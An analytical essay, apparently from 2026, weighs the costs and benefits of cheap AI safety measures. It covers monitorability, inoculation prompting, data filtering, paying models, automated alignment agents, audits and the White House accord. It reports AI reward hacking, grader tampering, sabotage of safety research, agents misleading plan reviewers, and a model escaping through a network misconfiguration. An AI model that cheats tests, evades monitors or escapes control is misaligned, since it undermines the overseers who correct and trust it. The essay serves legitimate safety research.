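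The cost of monitoring is also rising. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now monitors all of Astra's tool use in customer deployments, at "significant compute cost". Even if the price of monitoring stayed the same, a monitor that caught 80% of misbehaviour in one generation and 60% in the next would cost a third more for each case it caught. A developer could recover some protection by using a smaller model or making the model reason for longer, but it would then also incur the monitorability tax.

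OpenAI has no replacement ready for chain-of-thought monitoring. It is studying monitors that read a model's activations and training that encourages a model to confess, and it hopes to reverse the decline in monitorability in later models. Korbak posted that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", Gizmodo reports. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) confirms the method is losing effectiveness, and predicts that monitoring will probably never again be as easy as it is today. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't said what the limit is, so outsiders could not tell if a later model crossed it.

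A developer should still keep its models' reasoning readable, because a monitor can learn things from even Astra's reasoning that it can't learn from the model's actions. Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, said that the investigation would have been greatly undermined without chains of thought. But while keeping reasoning readable was effective and required little sacrifice in 2025, by the following September it required more sacrifice and was less effective. Researchers who estimate its value from the 2025 results will overrate it for the more capable models that most need monitoring. The resources developers save by using it now would be well used to find its replacement.

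## Small changes to training and incentives

Some safety techniques change how a developer trains or rewards a model and may need little attention afterwards, whereas monitoring a model's reasoning takes compute on every task. A developer can add a sentence to its training prompts, leave dangerous documents out of the training text, or promise the model something in return for cooperation. Researchers have run experiments on the first two, but the promise is still only a proposal.

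### Permission to cheat

Developers often train coding models by rewarding any program that passes a set of tests. A model can earn the reward without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can end the program before the tests run or copy the expected answers into its code.

The damage can spread beyond code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model that learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. This is emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have the same effect. Models in their study that learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful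 goals, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026).

Developers can fix the tests, but that takes a lot of staff time, as Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments showed. Inoculation prompting changes the instructions instead of the faulty task. During training, the developer tells the model in the prompt that cheating is allowed, or even asks it to cheat. The developer leaves that sentence out when people use the model.

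*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the idea with a harmless example. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the sentence makes the Spanish less surprising to the model, so there is less pressure during training to change its general behaviour.

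Training usually changes a model more when the example is one the model gave a low probability. A common measure of how unlikely an example is to the model is −ln p, where p is that probability. In a hypothetical case, if a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 1%, the measure is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. If permission to cheat raises the probability to 60%, the measure falls to −ln 0.60 = 0.5, so training on that answer would usually change the model much less.

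This explanation is probably incomplete. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts which draw out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But one of the models they tested, Qwen 2, didn't cheat in response to any of the prompts before training, and the prompts still protected it.

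Wichers and colleagues trained that model on coding answers that all cheated. The model cheated less and solved more problems with inoculation than without it. With two of the four prompts they tried, it solved more problems than it had before training. The technique also worked on three other kinds of flawed data, which led models to flatter users, write toxic replies or rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

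The measured loss of usefulness was small. A developer often can't tell which training tasks are faulty, so it may have to add the sentence to good ones too. When Wichers and colleagues did this, the models performed about as well on their tasks as without the sentence. However, a model trained on forum replies became worse at following instructions.

These experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so permission to cheat could make it cheat sooner. Jose and Stastny tested this with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Models trained without an inoculation prompt learned to cheat nearly all the time and became broadly misaligned. Models trained with one also learned to cheat, but on tests of other misconduct, such as blackmail and framing a colleague, they scored about the same as models that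 had never learned to cheat.

In this setting, inoculation prevented the wider misconduct but not the cheating. A company would still have a commercial reason to fix its tests, because customers would dislike a coding model that cheats. The technique mainly protects against faults in the tests that staff miss.

Results from other groups differ. MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation the most reliable of the remedies they tried, but Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. Jose and Stastny used five training runs for each condition, so their result is unlikely to be luck. But each run had only 24 steps, far fewer than a company's training runs, and Wichers and colleagues saw signs that longer training can weaken the protection.

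### Misconduct that standard tests miss

An inoculated model has still been trained on the bad behaviour, and a later prompt may trigger it. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated against insecure code could become broadly misaligned again when given a prompt stating that they wrote *secure* code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with three sets of training data. Their inoculated models passed the standard tests but sometimes misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the new prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning.

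The problem was smaller when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear. Commercial reinforcement learning usually has both features, so it may leave fewer of these triggers than the experiments did. Dubiński and colleagues think inoculation can be worth using even under the experimental conditions, because it often removes misconduct when no trigger is present and reduces it when one is.

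The triggers matter most for models that are used for the same kinds of tasks they were trained on. For example, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks will regularly be given code if a company sells it as a programming assistant. Testers therefore need to include prompts that resemble the training tasks, which slightly raises the technique's cost.

Inoculation also requires the developer to know in advance which behaviour it wants to prevent, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective. Anthropic warns in its summary of that work that this may make it hard to choose a good prompt in advance. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked more willing to misbehave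 when asked to. They suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses harmful requests.

Jose and Stastny tried to avoid these problems by changing the model's beliefs before reinforcement learning began. They trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models with no protection. The single sentence took less work and was safer. The result also suggests that what a model says about its own beliefs is an unreliable way to judge a technique.

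### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Inoculation is meant to limit what a model learns from bad examples. A developer can also remove the examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data to see whether a model trained without it would be harder to misuse. They focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can't put a classifier between such a model and its users, and people can usually undo safety training with a few hundred steps of further training.

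Their filter works in two stages, like the classifiers that screen requests to Claude. A program first searches each document for a list of terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further review. A small language model then classifies the rest to determine which to remove. For some of the training text, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search flagged, because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones.

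O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text filtered to remove dangerous topics. The filtered models did far worse on tests of those topics, and no better than chance on one type of test. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the filtering withstood 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. However, these attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and a determined group could use much more computing power.

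Filtering used 0.83% of the compute for training the model. This share should be smaller for larger models, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the share would fall to about 0.08%. Unlike a classifier on customers' requests, the filter adds no compute to each answer.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to the filtered material. They tested general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, and high school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap so much with what the filter removes, so a vaccine researcher might notice a loss that these tests couldn't detect. The safety tests used multiple-choice and similar questions about biology, which don't directly measure whether a model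 could help someone make a weapon.

The protection fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model that can search the web could find such text itself. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material, reduced this weakness. But no combination of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

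This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one model without the dangerous knowledge and give verified researchers access to a database containing that knowledge. That might spare biologists some of the false alarms they had with Fable 5, although the company would still have to check who they were.

Several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have said that they filter pretraining data for harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed or how it had measured the results. O'Brien and colleagues' own models were much weaker than commercial ones, so the effect of filtering on a leading model remains uncertain. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology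 left in its training data.

### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Inoculation and filtering are both meant to keep bad behaviour or knowledge out of a model. Under a 2026 proposal, a developer would accept that training may leave a model with some unintended preferences, and would satisfy the ones that are easy to satisfy. For example, a model that has learned to seek high scores might care about the score itself. The developer could give it a high score whether or not it did the task well, as long as the model wasn't caught undermining the developer's control.

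The argument has three main premises. Some unintended preferences probably take few resources to satisfy, as hunger usually does for people. They become dangerous mostly when a model's best way to satisfy them is to break the rules. Punishing the model each time it breaks the rules may only teach it to hide its violations better.

The suggested payment has two parts. A model that appears to cooperate gets a guaranteed amount, b, plus a small bonus for good work:

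payment = b + (1 − b) × task score

The task score runs from 0 to 1, and a model caught tampering with the grader gets 0. Suppose b is 0.9 and a model faces a task it can't do. If it admits this, it gets 0.9. If it tampers, it gets 1 unless it is caught, so tampering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Without the guaranteed amount b, admitting failure gets 0, and tampering has the higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success.

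The model also has to believe the promise. If it thinks there is only an 80% chance that the developer will keep it, admitting failure is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and tampering has the higher expected value if the chance of getting caught is below 28%. Models have good reason to doubt such promises, because developers control much of what models learn and often test them in artificial situations. A developer that wants a model to trust it would have to keep its promises even in experiments.

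The same formula might make a model less useful, because with b at 0.9, perfect work earns only 0.1 more than no work. A model that had kept trying after ten failed attempts because it wanted the reward might now give up after two. Some people who commented on the proposal expected no loss of usefulness, while others thought a loss would almost certainly make the idea unworkable. More training might restore the model's effort, but it might also make the model harder to satisfy.

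On the other hand, a model that no longer seeks a higher score might do better work where nobody can check the results. This includes much of safety research, where a model that seeks approval could produce work that is convincing but wrong. If the model's other motives are mostly good, satisfying its drive for a high score would give those motives more influence.

If the model's other motives are bad, the same change could be disastrous. Suppose a model mostly wants high scores but also has a weak desire for power. Once it has its high score, the desire for power may guide most of what it does. The developer would therefore need to know that the model has no ambitious hidden goals, which is much harder to establish than whether it likes high scores. A very capable model that was confident it could take control might also do so whatever the developer offered it. Some people would object that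 a developer that knows its model has unintended preferences should stop and fix them. Proponents of the change agree that this would be better but expect that people who care about safety often won't have the authority to stop.

To find out what a model wants, the developer would offer it choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something better, and raise the payment until the model preferred it. Satisfying the model's preference could cost almost nothing or quite a lot. For example, if a model wanted the developer to compute a training update from every answer, even if the update was then discarded, inference costs would rise by about 70%.

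The proposal is essentially untested. Its author tried a simple version in two chats with Claude Opus 4.6, offering a choice between a donation to charity and a chance of whatever cheap thing the model wanted most. Claude mostly denied having such preferences. It reluctantly chose an option in one chat and declined to choose in the other. Two chats are too few to show whether the technique makes a model safer or less useful.

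### Running costs and discovery costs

Under the working test, whether a technique is "cheap" depends on what it costs a company to use. Discovering the technique and showing that it works can cost far more. The table lists these costs separately for the three techniques.

| | Inoculation prompting | Filtering pretraining data | Satisfying cheap preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Almost none | Under 1% of training compute | From almost none to about 70% more for inference |
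| Other teams' work | Whoever runs the training has to accept a changed prompt | The pretraining team has to use the filtered text | Everyone who rewards the model has to keep the promise |
| Delay | Little or none | A day or two in the published experiment | Unknown, since each new model needs its own experiments |
| Can one small team handle it? | Mostly | It can build the filter but not insist on its use | Only for the copies of the model it runs itself |
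| Discovery | Trying several prompts and training a model with each | Training whole models from scratch to see what they lose | Finding out what a model wants and whether it has worse goals |

Inoculation is the closest to something the ten concerned employees could introduce on their own. They would need a colleague's permission to change the training prompts, but nobody's daily work would get harder. Filtering uses little compute, but the company has to agree to it before pretraining starts. If the filter removes something valuable, the company may have to teach the model that material later or pretrain it again. The ten could try satisfying the preferences of the models that help them with safety research, but they couldn't make a promise for the whole company.

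Testing a filter can take far more compute than running it. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested used 0.83% as much compute as training one model, but they trained multiple models to test it. A company that trusts their results can avoid most of the testing expense, though it would probably want to run some tests of its own.

A company that discovers a technique itself can spread the work over many models. Suppose a team spends 400 hours finding a good inoculation method and 10 hours applying it to each model. The first model takes 410 hours, but the average over ten models is 50. If outside researchers publish the method, the company spends only the 10 hours per model, plus whatever time it takes to check the method. Outsiders can therefore help most with techniques that are hard to discover but easy to use.

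### Automating the search

AI systems may also make it easier to discover useful training changes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each test had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

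The agents improved their scores on all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvements were often partial. In two runs on flattery, for instance, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the models. That is less than the $1,200 one person would earn in eight hours.

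Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to each spend up to eight hours on a method. On the seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that agents can try many more methods than people can for the same money.

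The fixes largely preserved college-level knowledge, school maths and instruction following, the abilities that Chen and colleagues measured. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the original model's interval. That rule can miss a sizeable loss. On a test with 500 questions, a model that gets about 60% right has an interval of roughly 4.3 points either way, so a method could lower the score by more than 8 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure other skills, such as programming, or check whether the fixes would still work after a long period of reinforcement learning.

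In a more realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Training on so few examples would cost very little. However, Sonnet was trying to raise that specific score, which covers only the ten problems, while Anthropic's training had to address many other problems as well.

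Chen and colleagues found that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in a few, it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. They warn that an agent that pursued a high score more persistently might be harder to catch.

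Even with automation, people also have to build good tests, which takes a lot of work. Each problem needed three to five tests for the agents to work on and another that they couldn't see. When the agents worked on only one test, their methods didn't carry over to others. For a problem that nobody can measure yet, such as a kind of scheming that appears only in more capable models, the agents would have no score to improve.

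*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage research could make serious errors in it that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then be confident in a model that wasn't safe. Experiments show how this might happen. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt looked like a coding task. An agent searching for a simple fix could easily settle on a method like that, because its score would go up. To catch the mistake, people would have to look at the original model's training data and write tests that resemble it.

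## When cost does not decide what is adopted

A company that uses inoculation prompting can test several prompts and keep the best, or it can use the first one someone suggests. Neither costs much, and a regulator or journalist could hardly tell which it had done. A company that wants a safer model will probably run the tests, but one that only wants its critics to stop complaining has little reason to.

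Shlegeris's model, in which a developer gets as much safety as its budget allows, doesn't describe that second company. In his post for Redwood Research, he limits the model to cases where whoever presses the company judges safety as the advocate does. This is true of a rushed reasonable developer and of a company that bargains with well-informed staff. When the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, the company tries to satisfy those people, and how much a technique protects has much less bearing on whether the company adopts it. Shlegeris thinks such cases are plausibly more important than the simple bargain.

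### Staff, assessors and legislators

Suppose a company's staff are angry because an AI agent deleted a colleague's files, and the company will give up as much as 5% of its speed to calm them. A rule that agents must ask before deleting anything would slow the company by 3% and end the complaints, but it would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 1%. Using a second model to monitor the agents would slow the company by 4% and cut the risk by 20%, but the staff aren't asking for this because few of them have thought much about catastrophe. Doing both would slow the company by 7%, which is more than it will accept, so it adopts only the deletion rule.

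The company is still choosing efficiently, but it is maximizing goodwill rather than safety for each unit of usefulness it gives up. An advocate could instead try to make colleagues angry about the missing monitor. Shlegeris warns that this method is indirect and might be clumsy in practice.

Outside risk assessors may understand the danger much better than a company's staff do, but their arguments have to seem reasonable to some important audience, such as a government. They therefore focus on what they can justify to that audience, and the company improves whatever they focus on. For example, an assessor might suspect from a few odd transcripts that a model is scheming, but find it easier to defend a count of successful jailbreaks. If only the count goes into the report, the company has a reason to block jailbreaks but none to investigate the transcripts.

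Legislators can require particular measures, and companies then look for the least costly way to comply. An advocate can still compare costs and benefits when proposing requirements, but Shlegeris calls this "a huge mess". The advocate has to pick the measures in advance, choose them partly for how well outsiders can verify them, and guess how company lobbyists will change the text. The measures may also become less useful over time. A law requiring chain-of-thought monitoring would have looked like excellent value in 2025, but a year later such monitoring revealed less about OpenAI's newest model.

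### A cap on yearly risk

A law could avoid choosing techniques by limiting the risk itself. For example, it could forbid a company to impose more than X% risk of an AI takeover per year. The company would then choose techniques to

minimise: c₁ + c₂ + … , over the techniques it adopts

subject to: starting risk × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … ≤ X%

A cap on risk reverses the earlier budget problem by limiting risk instead of cost. If the starting risk is 10% a year and the cap is 5%, the company in the earlier example would adopt technique C, the rule that a person must approve every risky action. A developer with a budget of 15 should also choose C. A cap would therefore restore the efficient tradeoff, even at a company that didn't care about takeover.

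Shlegeris doubts that governments will pass such a law with a realistic risk figure in it. He expects companies to impose a takeover risk of about 10% or 20% per year. At 10% a year, the chance of a takeover within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%, and at 20% it is 67%. Regulators who believed these figures would take much more drastic action, such as coordinating with other countries, rather than argue about which of the two to allow.

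If a law did set a cap, he would therefore expect the companies' risk assessments to be wrong, rather than the cap to be too high. Suppose the cap is 1% and the true risk is 10%. The company can make its AI ten times safer, or it can find assumptions that bring the estimate down to 1%. The second option is far cheaper, and a regulator who can't measure the risk independently will struggle to object.

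### Political feasibility

When cost doesn't determine what a company adopts, Shlegeris suggests rating safety measures by political feasibility. A measure is more feasible if advocates need to spend less of their resources to get companies to adopt it. The loss of usefulness to the company is an important part of feasibility, but he thinks it might not account for most of it.

Political feasibility also depends on how easily people understand the request. "Let independent experts inspect the company" needs no explanation, whereas a request to hide the chain of thought from graders needs several sentences, even though it may cost the company much less. Feasibility also depends on who supports the measure. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) announced in September that 26 attorneys general from both parties wanted federal oversight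 of safety testing and government-led responses to incidents, with public findings. They cited the Hugging Face break-in. An advocate whose request fits demands like these already has powerful allies. People will also press harder for a measure if they can check whether the company has adopted it.

An older argument in AI governance is that there is a tradeoff between a proposal's feasibility (its chance of adoption) and its usefulness (how much it would reduce risk once adopted). This is usefulness to the advocate, almost the reverse of how Shlegeris uses the word. For example, outsiders could audit a company every quarter and stop large training runs that lacked strong evidence of safety, or the company could audit itself and report anything its staff considered dangerous. Companies would much prefer to audit themselves, but this would protect people less.

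The demanding proposal can still be the better one to campaign for. If it has a 10% chance of adoption and would cut risk by 40%, its expected reduction in risk is 4%. A mild proposal that has a 60% chance of adoption and would cut risk by 5% has an expected reduction of only 3%.

Both arguments weigh a measure's benefit against the difficulty of getting it adopted. But the older one mostly treats a measure as infeasible because it is demanding, with exceptions such as cybersecurity, which even a selfish company wants. Shlegeris's version allows more exceptions. A demanding measure may be feasible because the public wants it and can see whether it happens, while an easy one may never be adopted because no one outside the field has heard of it.

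According to the older argument, once a company has agreed to a weak standard, the pressure on it may also fade, making a stronger standard harder to win. The worst case is safety theatre, where a company adopts measures for show that do little to reduce the danger. Shlegeris sees two ways for advocates to respond. They can increase a company's motivation to reduce risks, or at least to appear to, and then steer that motivation towards measures that work, or they can campaign for particular actions.

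Researchers can help by developing techniques that still work at a company that isn't very sincere about safety. This is one reason Shlegeris has favoured AI control over alignment research. A tester can evaluate control measures by having a model attempt sabotage and checking whether the measures stop it. An outsider would find it harder to establish whether training has given a model good motives.

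### A costlier measure that outsiders can check

Suppose a group of advocates can campaign for one of two measures. One is to review training environments carefully and remove any that reward a model for cheating. The other is to disconnect the training computers from the live internet. Outsiders can see that the review took place, but not how careful it was. They can test the disconnection by trying to reach the internet from those computers.

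| | Review of environments | No live internet |
|---|---|---|
| Speed given up, if done properly | 2% | 4% |
| Risk removed, if done properly | 20% | 15% |
| Risk removed, if done badly | 4% | 5% |
| Chance that a reluctant company does it properly | 20% | 90% |
| Risk removed on average | 7.2% | 14% |

For a sincere company, the review is better, since it removes more risk for half the loss of speed. But a reluctant company is likely to hurry through it, which reduces its average benefit to (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 4) = 7.2%. The cut-off's average is (0.9 × 15) + (0.1 × 5) = 14%. The advocates should prefer the review only if they think the company is more than 62.5% likely to do it properly.

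The cut-off is likely to meet more resistance because it slows the company more. Say the advocates need four months of campaigning to win the review and six to win the cut-off. The cut-off still removes about 2.3% of the risk for each month of work, compared with 1.8% for the review.

The result depends on a good test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. An inspector who read only the company's network policy could easily miss a configuration error like the one that let a model out in September.

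### Illinois's annual audits

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls for doing so. The law also requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Fox 32 Chicago's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* describes the audit as a review of whether developers follow their own policies.

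The audits therefore favour whatever a company can write down and document. A company that promises to monitor all of its agents' work and manages 97% has broken its promise, while one that promises "appropriate" monitoring and covers 30% might pass. The law limits this somewhat by requiring companies to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification, so outsiders can at least see when a promise is weakened.

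A company would get credit in the audit for inoculation prompting or filtering pretraining data only if its framework included the technique. The audit does not rank techniques by how much protection they give for their cost. But another of the law's requirements may be very good value. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers must run an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns, send monthly updates to those who use it, and summarise the reports for directors every quarter. Running the channel would take little money or compute and would help people like Shlegeris's ten concerned employees, who have evidence but not much influence.

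The law was politically feasible. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed it. Anthropic also supported it. The audits were the disputed part. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes the industry group TechNet's objection that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". If auditors respond by keeping to questions with clear answers, they will check paperwork more than danger. An auditor can easily check whether a company reported an incident within the law's 72-hour limit, but judging whether the company's monitor would catch a scheming model is much harder.

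### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company agreed to run controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and requires that models not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This last requirement closely matches the summer's incidents, so here too a visible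 failure seems to have shaped what people asked for.

The accord favours monitoring and detection, which can be good value. But the outside evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. OpenAI's monitor adds about 20% to inference compute. A rival could install one that added 2% and caught far less, and an evaluator could truthfully report that it was operating as intended. The rival would then have the same standing under the accord as OpenAI, for a tenth of the added compute.

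The signatories also did not choose a common auditor or testing method. They said they would meet to set standards, and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Its standards could close the gap between strong and weak monitors, or they could require only what the least careful member already does. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord could therefore be a first draft of a law, but it could also give politicians a reason not to write one, which is the risk of crowding out raised in the older argument.

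### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this access as roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, although customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators start on more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing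 one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against the company. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine its alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they get far less access than an employee. They can't read the company's internal chat, their engagements are short, and no evaluator is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the research teams'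 members and choose which staff they speak to.

Specialist evaluators judge safety much as an advocate would, so pressure from them should distort a company's choices less than pressure from an audit of paperwork. Two of the claims Apollo will test are that training didn't reward subversion and that a monitor could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. To support them, OpenAI has to keep good training records and its models' reasoning readable. The records are useful and take little effort to keep. It has become harder to keep reasoning readable, but doing so still offers protection that is difficult to get any other way.

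Even so, the evaluators, like Shlegeris's risk assessors, can only use what they can defend in public. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions over lunch that everybody ignores a certain alert, for example, that may never appear in the report. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

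Checking also takes a lot of work. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, though they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a person's. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." A technique that leaves a short, clear record therefore has an advantage over one that leaves millions of transcripts, even if the latter protects more.

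### Safety cases before training

OpenAI put forward a stricter rule for itself on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

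*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. A person from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the documents, and the leader in charge of the run answers for the case in performance reviews.

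The vetoes add more protection when the reviewers decide independently. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of stopping an unsafe run, and their decisions were independent, at least one would stop it 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. In practice they would have read the same documents and feel the same pressure to release a model, so the figure would be lower.

Several techniques in the proposal take little effort for the protection they give. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof storage for records of what agents did, and keeping the chain of thought away from automated graders. Others take a lot of work, such as reviewing training data by hand and repeatedly attacking the company's own research systems. The people who choose among them work at the company and can see the evidence, so this case comes closer to Shlegeris's original model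 than the Illinois law or the accord does.

Having to write a safety case still gives a team a reason to choose techniques that produce evidence, which aren't always the ones that protect most. A team that used inoculation prompting would have to show that it worked on this particular model, which could take more effort than the technique itself. The team might prefer to run another test that it expected to pass. The dissenting report is meant to catch this. It would take only some of one person's time, but that person has to feel free to object.

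The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, so they left out the risk from models already in use at OpenAI. By 18 November, the company said it was using safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review at each stage from training to public release. It also said these requirements were slowing its releases. Nobody outside the company has confirmed how strictly it applies them.

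### A limit on capability

Around the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this. It resembles the yearly cap on the chance of a takeover that Shlegeris considered, but it limits capability, which is easier to measure.

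OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. For the first limit, it suggests that the safeguards focus on how well people can monitor the model. That would favour readable reasoning and monitors that inspect a model's activations. It would also give companies a reason to accept the monitorability tax, which they might otherwise avoid because their rivals avoid it.

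OpenAI says its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. A shared limit could solve that problem only if the companies could check one another, which they can't do at present. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvement from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code that outsiders can't verify.

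## Objections to putting cheap techniques first

A researcher who works on cheap safety techniques before expensive ones is relying on five premises:

- AI companies will adopt cheap techniques.
- These techniques appreciably reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- Outside researchers add something that companies wouldn't have produced themselves.
- Companies don't use up the gain by taking more risk.
- The work doesn't lead people to ask less of companies.

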